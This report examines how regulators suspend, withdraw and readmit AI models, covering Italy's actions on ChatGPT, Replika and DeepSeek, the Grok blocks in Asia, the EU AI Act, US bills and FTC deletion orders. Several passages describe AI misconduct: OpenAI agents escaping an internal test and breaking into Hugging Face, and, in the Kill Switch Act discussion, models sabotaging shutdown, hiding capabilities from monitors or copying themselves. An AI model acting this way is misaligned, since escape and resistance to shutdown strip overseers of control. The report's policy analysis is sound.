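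In the same decision, the Garante conceded that the problem of false information about people, one of the grounds for the original block, was "far from resolved". ChatGPT had by then been back for eighteen months. I suspect most engineers would say the Garante had little choice, because no language model is fully accurate and requiring full accuracy would have kept ChatGPT out of Italy for good.

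On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the whole decision, including the fine (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no base in Europe, so any national privacy authority could act against it. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary and became the company's lead authority for Europe. The court held that the Garante should then have handed its unfinished case to the Irish regulator. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the original block was not at issue.

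The annulled decision included a finding that OpenAI had breached one of its conditions for returning, so no penalty for that breach now stands. A company allowed back under conditions can apparently come under a new regulator while they still apply, and the new regulator may care less about them. OpenAI had incorporated the subsidiary four days after the bug. The court made no finding about the company's motives, and the timing may be a coincidence.

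### Replika

The Garante had used the same emergency power two months before the ChatGPT order, against Replika, a chatbot that its American developer, Luka, offers as a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante acted on 2 February 2023 after press reports and some checks of its own. It objected that Replika had no working age check and gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

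Luka blocked Italian users and asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the order. In June it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. The Garante suspended the order on 22 June, on six conditions. Luka had waited twenty weeks for such a list, compared with twelve days for OpenAI. Most of the conditions concerned privacy information and keeping out minors. One required a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that Replika would not repeat them, which addressed the chatbot's behaviour more directly than any of the conditions for ChatGPT.

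In July Luka wrote that it had met all six conditions. For example, a cookie would make a child who gave an age below 18 wait 24 hours before entering a different date of birth, though a teenager with a second browser and a second email address could presumably get round this. Luka said it would apply the measures when it reopened in Italy, and the Garante let the company choose the reopening date.

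In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. When announcing the fine, it said technical checks had found Replika's age verification still deficient, nearly two years after Luka's letter. Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the Garante's published copy lists the challenge as pending. According to *AI*, a notice the European Data Protection Board republished without endorsing, the Garante also reserved the right to open a separate case on the legal basis for processing data throughout the life of the underlying AI system.

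### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea had doubts about where its users' data went. The app was removed from South Korean app stores and returned after about ten weeks, while Italy's order against DeepSeek has no end date.

The Garante sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to European privacy law. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists breaches including a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. The authority called the measure "definitive", although its investigation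 was still open, and set no conditions for a return.

The block was never complete. On the day of the order, the Garante found that the website still worked and registered users could log in. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante later wrote to an association of internet providers, but had no legal power to make the providers cut off access.

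Meanwhile, another Italian authority was negotiating with DeepSeek over the same chatbot. AGCM (2025), the competition and consumer regulator, objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could invent answers. To settle the case, the company promised permanent warnings in Italian, terms of use in Italian and work on reducing the errors. AGCM accepted these promises in December 2025. Six days earlier, its officials had sent the chatbot a message and received a reply, so they could still use the service more than ten months after the first authority had banned DeepSeek from handling Italians' data.

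The privacy order still appears to be in force. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary published in July 2026, lists it among the year's main actions and does not mention it being lifted.

DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It appointed a local representative and admitted to the commission that it had not taken enough account of Korean privacy law. On 15 February 2025, it removed its app from Korean app stores on the commission's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

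The commission then investigated and reported in April that DeepSeek had transferred data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It stopped doing so on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete the prompts it had already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, with a revised privacy policy for Korean users.

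Longo suggests that privacy law is hard to enforce against a foreign company with no office in Europe and no particular interest in the European market. That explains why DeepSeek could ignore the Garante, but not why it behaved so differently in Korea, where it had also lacked a representative. DeepSeek was also willing to deal with another Italian regulator, AGCM. The speed of the Garante's order may have mattered. It came two days after the first questions and did not list the repairs DeepSeek needed to make. The breaches themselves suggested some, such as translating the privacy policy, which would have been easy, and moving the data out of China, which would have been much harder.

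### Grok in South-East Asia

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines did so a few days later. The three governments acted under rules on illegal online content and cybercrime, and they objected to what the system produced.

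Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices that month. It said the companies had mainly pointed to their tools for reporting abuse, which work only after someone has made an image. It wanted safeguards that would prevent the images.

X announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Asian blocks probably contributed to this decision, but regulators in Europe and the United States were also pressing the company.

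The Philippines agreed to restore access to Grok after about a week, once xAI had promised to change the image tools there. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Its regulator went further than accepting a promise and said it had confirmed that X had put the required safeguards in place, but it told the public little about how it had checked. Indonesia waited until 1 February, when its communications ministry accepted a letter from X setting out the steps it was taking. The ministry called the return conditional and said it would keep testing the measures and could block Grok again if it found further violations.

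Indonesia's terms are the closest of the three to probation, because they combine continued checks with an explicit threat. But they include no published threshold, so it is unclear how many bad images would count as a violation. This matters because a filter is likely to reduce the number of such images without eliminating them. In early February, Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain found that Grok would still sometimes sexualise photographs, even when told that the person had not consented. Their tests do not prove that the promises made in Asia were broken, but they give reason to doubt that a letter was enough.

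Italy used privacy law to address the same kind of harm. In 2025 the Garante provisionally blocked Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images. For general-purpose chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT, it only warned users that making deepfakes of other people could break the law.

### Promises and tests

Written promises suited the early Italian conditions fairly well, because any user could have noticed if OpenAI had failed to publish a privacy notice. Officials can check a promise about a model's behaviour only by testing the model against a set failure rate, as the regulator did in the invented Pip case. The Grok cases needed tests of that kind, but no government published any before letting the service return.

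South Korea did the most visible checking. Its commission had traced DeepSeek's data transfers before downloads resumed, but the company still had to show that it had deleted the old prompts. The US government published no conditions for Anthropic in advance, but its own specialists tested the new safeguards on Claude. Italy was far more open about what it wanted from OpenAI, but seems to have relied on the company's word that it had complied.

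| Case | Law and trigger | Time blocked | Terms of return | Check before return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy; data leak, training data, no age check | 4 weeks, 2023 | Nine published conditions, two due later | Company's letter; no tests described | Returned; later fine annulled |
| Replika, Italy | Privacy; risks to minors | 20 weeks until the order went on hold, 2023 | Six conditions | Company's letter | €5 million fine, under appeal |
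| DeepSeek, Italy | Privacy; unclear data use, storage in China | No end date, from January 2025 | None set | None | No lifting announced; website reachable in December 2025 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy; transfers without consent | About 10 weeks, 2025 (new downloads only) | Changes to data handling, deletion of old prompts | Regulator's investigation | Downloads resumed |
| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime and content; sexualised images | About a week, 2026 | Promised changes to image tools | None published | Access restored |
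| Grok, Malaysia | Content; sexualised images | 12 days, 2026 | Preventive safeguards | Regulator said it had confirmed them | Access restored |
| Grok, Indonesia | Content; sexualised images | About 3 weeks, 2026 | Written undertakings | Company's letter; tests to follow | Conditional return |

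## Which laws let an authority withdraw an AI model?

Italy took ChatGPT offline under privacy law, and the US government used export control law against Claude. Laws written for AI seldom give officials a comparable power. Perez searched forty AI governance instruments for three things: a public authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the means of halting. He found at least one of these in binding form in seven: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two South Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act has a binding provision aimed at a general-purpose model rather than the products built on it. He found no rule in any of the forty on who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

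The figure of seven out of forty makes this power look rarer than it is, because thirteen of the forty are US state statutes on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or companies' own commitments. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and privacy law, under which more than one chatbot has been taken offline.

### Dangerous systems under the EU AI Act

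National market surveillance authorities enforce the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

The main procedure for systems, in the European Commission's *Article 79*, runs as follows:

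1. A national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does too little, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It reports the measure, and the company's arguments against it, to the Commission and the other member states.
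4. The Commission and the other national authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.
5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must restrict the system in their own markets too.

The company therefore gets a chance to act before the authority imposes anything. By contrast, Italy's order against DeepSeek came two days after the first questions.

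*Article 82* covers only "high-risk" systems (those with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants) that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The national authority orders the company to remove the risk and can set a deadline. The Commission then consults the company and the countries concerned, decides whether the order was justified, and can propose a different measure. Perez points out that other countries do not have to follow if the Commission sides with the authority, although they would if the system broke the rules.

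*Article 83* covers formal failures, such as failing to register a high-risk system or to affix the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU rules. The authority first tells the provider to correct the failure. If it persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or make sure that the provider withdraws or recalls it. Here, at least, it is clear how the system can return, because the provider can supply whatever was missing.

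These articles appear to leave a gap. Article 79 leads to a withdrawal only if the system breaks a rule, and Article 82 covers systems that follow the rules only if they are high-risk. A companion chatbot that harms some of its users may not be high-risk, and it may not break a rule unless it manipulates or exploits people in a way the Act prohibits. General product safety law might still apply.

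Since an amendment in July 2026, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company developed both, with some exceptions, under the European Commission's *Article 75*. If Pip-3 counted as a general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise Pip, while national authorities would supervise the homework tutor and the hotel assistant, which other firms built. Stopping all three at once would require action against the model itself.

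### Withdrawing a model under Article 93

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Perez explains that the Commission is free to decide whether to make a request, but a provider that fails to comply with one can be fined.

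The AI Office would probably start a case by gathering information. It can demand documents and then access to the model for testing. It may also act if the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, warns it that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

The AI Office can choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. The Act classes the most capable models as models with systemic risk because their failures could affect the EU as a whole. If the provider of such a model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The model would then stay on sale under enforceable conditions, much like probation without a prior ban.

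Under the article, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, but the clause on withdrawal contains no such test. Read literally, this makes the harsher measure easier to trigger, although the EU's general principle of proportionality would probably stop the Commission from using it first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to non-compliance or a serious systemic risk.

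Article 93 also sets no time limit on a withdrawal and no conditions for a model's return. Presumably the Commission could write conditions into its request, or accept binding commitments later. It is also unclear what recalling a model involves, because the Act defines recall only for systems.

If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which might be less than the company would lose by leaving the European market.

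Many developers have also promised to withdraw dangerous models themselves. Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree that if a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, they will keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. But Perez notes that each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

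In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many policies used words like "severe" without measurable definitions. Some companies have since revised their policies. Perez read the policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in force in 2026 and found promises to delay or withhold development or deployment, but no provision for a model that is already running.

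### When the EU's powers apply, and their use so far

The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over models began on schedule. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

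| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as those on manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 (2027 for models already on the market) |
| Commission's power to withdraw models and fine their providers | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
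| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 79, 82 and 83 have applied since August 2026, but the last two cover almost no systems yet because even the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The prohibitions that took effect this week are more immediately useful. If Grok undressed people in photographs again, European officials could act under a rule written to prohibit that. The extra time for older models matters less, since today's leading models all came out after August 2025.

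The Commission has used its new powers cautiously. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market.

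On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a journalist's question about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

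The Commission may not be able to build a case quickly. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports. Yicai adds that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

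The Commission is still working on its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers, which might make it harder for their own engineers to challenge the evidence.

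### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Officials in three Asian countries can order a halt more directly, but only to a system or service. The table is based on the texts that Perez reproduces.

| Law | Who can order a halt | Trigger | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | State agencies | A serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 35 (older systems) | The state authority for AI | Its own finding that the system risks serious harm | Suspension or termination |
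| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach of the Act, found by an investigation | An end to the breach, or its correction |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The relevant regulators | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | Suspension of the service |
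| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The relevant regulators | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | An end to the service |

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also order a suspension whenever they think it necessary, whereas under Article 79 of the EU Act an authority must first wait for the company to fail to fix the problem. Article 35 of Vietnam's law gives a broader power that requires no incident, but it covers only systems that were running before the law took effect. That power lasts for a year, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. The power to order a "reassessment" suggests that somebody should examine a system again before it returns, but the law does not set out what the system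 would have to pass.

South Korea's emergency shutdown power dates from 2020. A company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to use it. The newer AI act, in force since January 2026, is slower because the minister can order a company to end a breach only after investigating and finding one. Ending the breach may or may not require the company to switch anything off. A company that lacked human oversight for a high-impact system, for example, might have to stop offering it until that oversight was in place, which at least implies a condition for return.

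China's rules mainly aim to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the fault, for example by further training the model. Regulators suspend the service only if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures cover chatbots that imitate people, so they would apply to Pip. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. App stores must refuse or remove offending apps. Fines are very small by European standards, at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) even when someone's health or life has been harmed.

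### Reports without a power to halt in the United States

Congress has not passed a law for halting AI models. States have passed many AI laws, but these mostly require companies to disclose or report information.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most relevant to powerful models. Both require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Under California's law, developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Perez objects that neither law tells officials what to do with a report or ensures that they have the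 expertise or authority to step in. Officials could therefore learn that a model is dangerous but have no power under these laws to stop it.

SB 53 may give California some indirect influence over whether a model is withdrawn. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy. In theory, the state could fine a company that broke a published promise to withdraw a dangerous model. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can avoid such a fine by not making the promise.

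Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, which typically require the operator to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. None requires the operator to end a conversation. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a halt. If a business that licenses an AI system removes the system's ability to label content as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the business's licence within 96 hours of finding out. That business must then stop using the system, which keeps running everywhere else.

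### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than any of these state laws by using general law to secure the deletion of models in two cases. Neither case involved a large commercial model of the kind behind a chatbot.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and trained a face recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had built, even partly, with users' biometric data. Destroying only the pictures would have let the company keep the model, which was the valuable part. Lawyers call this kind of forced deletion algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over its profits. The order set no conditions for the old model's return, because the complaint was about how the model had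 been made, which no repair could change. The company could still train another one on pictures it had permission to use.

The case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, comes closer to a ban followed by a conditional return. The FTC accused it of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. A 2024 court order, which the company agreed to, bars it from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models derived from them. After the ban, it can use such technology only with a monitoring programme that assesses the risks to customers, and it must stop if it cannot control them. None of the AI laws above provides for a fixed-term ban with conditions afterwards. However, the order binds only Rite Aid, so another retailer could still install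 the same software.

Both companies settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC could impose deletion on a developer that contested it. Compliance is also difficult to check because, as Perez points out, weights are quick to copy and a model can become hard to recognise after further training. In both cases the FTC relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

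Perez tried to measure how much these gaps matter, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, which date back to 2003, he used 80 to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Removing the cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

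In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide up like this:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or regulator | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Public authorities and courts therefore account for 99 stops, about 8 per cent of all the incidents.

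The two models gave the same answer 91 per cent of the time on whether AI was central, 80 per cent on what stopped the system and 60 per cent on feasibility. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 cases, mostly hard ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The main result still seems robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and that needed no correction, 83 per cent had no stop.

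The meaning of the 80 per cent figure is less certain. The database collects things that went wrong, so a system that was switched off in time may never appear in it. The definition of a stop is also narrow. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop" because the harm was already over. A regulator's ban on a model after a single completed accident might not count as a stop either.

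Perez also asked what was missing in the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but nobody had the means or the authority to carry one out. He concluded that the gap was legal in 506 of them, meaning that the technology to stop the system existed but no one had the authority to require its use. This is his main evidence that the law needs new powers, but it depends partly on his decision to class harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps. He reasoned that the victims chiefly lack a right to have the material removed. Banning the model would do little for many of them, since the images would still be online.

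The pattern reverses for the harms people tend to have in mind when they call for a model to be banned. The missing element was technical in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. For systems that act with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

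## What have lawmakers and researchers proposed?

Most proposals for stopping an AI model cover the order to stop it in much more detail than its return. A complete scheme has to specify what triggers a ban, who decides, how long the ban lasts, what the developer must show before the model comes back, who certifies this, and what supervision follows. American bills tend to define triggers precisely but leave everything after the shutdown vague. Researchers have thought more about time limits and proof.

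### Licences and tests

Senators discussed recalling dangerous models at a hearing on 25 July 2023, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*. Russell wanted regulators to recall systems that break the rules.

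That September Blumenthal, a Democrat, and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation. According to the CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, they called for an independent oversight body to license AI. A body that grants licences can usually suspend them too, so this one could have become a way to ban a single model. But the framework was a list of principles and had no rules for suspending or restoring a licence.

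Licensing models before release raises constitutional problems in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists questions under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. It still favours releasing powerful models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe, because reacting after release may be too late if a model pursues goals its developers never intended. That is also an argument against relying on bans alone, since a ban usually comes after someone has found a fault in a model already in use.

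Other critics think the individual model is the wrong thing to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that companies change their models' weights almost weekly, so a licence or a ban may describe a version that no longer exists. Regulating the firm would also cover its internal models, research practices and security. Frequent changes are a serious problem for anyone drafting a ban on one model, but an order can cover later versions, as the order against Pip-3 did. Supervising a company's general conduct also does not remove a faulty product from the market.

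In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another, narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and developers that did not take part would be barred from deploying theirs, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill would not require a passing score, so a model that did badly could stay on sale, at least until Congress adopted a permanent scheme.

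A federal draft bill from June 2026 would have developers send audit results to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, ArcaMax reports. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for ignoring the audit rules or misrepresenting material facts. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supports the effort but objects that "aggressive" auditing and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. A fine would not take a model out of use, but the audits might provide evidence for banning a model or allowing its return.

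California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. According to Perez, a "full shutdown" covered the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. The bill therefore largely let developers decide what would trigger a shutdown, and its shutdown provisions did not cover restarting.

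Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left no binding restrictions on companies building an extremely powerful technology. His complaint about the result was fair, but it did not answer Newsom's point about smaller models.

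### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create the most detailed American power to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with one Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It has not become law.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually. Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

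- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The government could order any of these after a "covered incident", in which a system does one of four things: sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; or escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

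The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide how to respond to an incident, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of how it ran), warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights would let testers compare the faulty model with the repaired one before any return.

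A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

None of this would have helped the government much in June. A jailbreak that outside researchers report does not fit any of the four kinds of incident if it involves no deaths, no large losses and no misbehaviour by the model itself. Pip would probably fall outside them too, unless it had caused at least ten deaths or a regulator could show that Pip's encouragement of self-harm amounted to pursuing a goal of its own.

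The bill may not even cover the event that its supporters cited. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing the agents when they escaped. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the agents once they had reached the open internet. The sponsors' text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the ambiguity.

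Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a more basic objection: an advanced model may resist being switched off by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. The bill partly addresses this by making sabotage and concealment grounds for an order. But the order goes to the company, so it would do little about a copy on a stranger's computer. In support of the bill, Moran argues that people must keep the ability to control the technology they build, according to the Office of Congressman Lieu. The risk of resistance is a reason to build that ability early, though no law can guarantee that it will work.

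TechRepublic also raises the effect on businesses that depend on a model, and here the sponsors have a better answer. The Secretary would have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving a dependent operation to a backup or an earlier version. If a fault appeared only in the latest release, returning to the previous one might keep most customers working.

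The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one. A company that fully repaired its model would have no procedure for seeking readmission from the Secretary except an appeal, and the deadlines for that would probably have passed. Perez adds that the emergency power requires an incident to have already happened, so the Secretary could not use it to prevent an imminent one.

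### Registers and certificates

A government could also stop a model by cancelling its registration, if customers were required to check that the model was registered. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models, an idea she first put forward in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. To register a model, a developer would have to tell the government in confidence how large it is, what data and computing power went into it, how it was tested, and what the developer knows about its abilities and risks, but would not have to pass any test.

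Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a worker may legally work in the country. Officials could therefore use the register to stop commercial use of a model. If they suspended Pip-3's registration, the firms behind the homework tutor and the hotel assistant would have to stop using it, and their software might check its status each time it sent the model a request. Foreign developers would also need to register in order to sell. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own internal use should have to check its registration.

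Under Hadfield's proposal, officials could suspend a model's registration when they detect "significant enough" risks. Her example is a developer disclosing a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet looked for in their own models. Those models could then go offline before anyone had found a fault in them. Their developers would presumably have to run the missing test to restore registration, but Hadfield does not specify the process, and Perez points out that the suspension has no time limit.

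Confidential disclosure gives companies a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, because finding them gives officials more grounds to suspend the model. Hadfield would punish incomplete or fraudulent disclosure, which deters companies from hiding test results but not from skipping the tests. She accepts that the burden on developers must be weighed against the benefits, and keeps the requirements minimal because she wants the register mainly to inform the government about what companies are building. Further rules could come later.

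Another of Hadfield's proposals, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, might supply the missing certifier. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private firms would then compete to turn that outcome into tests and requirements for developers. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient firm, so the government would license and oversee the firms according to the outcomes it has set. This safeguard works only if officials can tell when a firm's tests are too easy.

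*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying each use of a model separately. An application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, the means of shutting it down and the intended use. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and professional norms), effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In safety-critical fields, every score would have to reach its threshold. If all the thresholds were 70 and Pip scored 85, 80, 75, 60 and 90, the authority would refuse it because of the 60, even though the average is 78. The lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold, so a 75 that might really be a 68 would fail.

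The certificate would have an expiry date, and the authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. The authority could also approve a deployment with conditions, such as extra logging, a human veto or more frequent reassessment, which would amount to probation for a model that had just returned from suspension.

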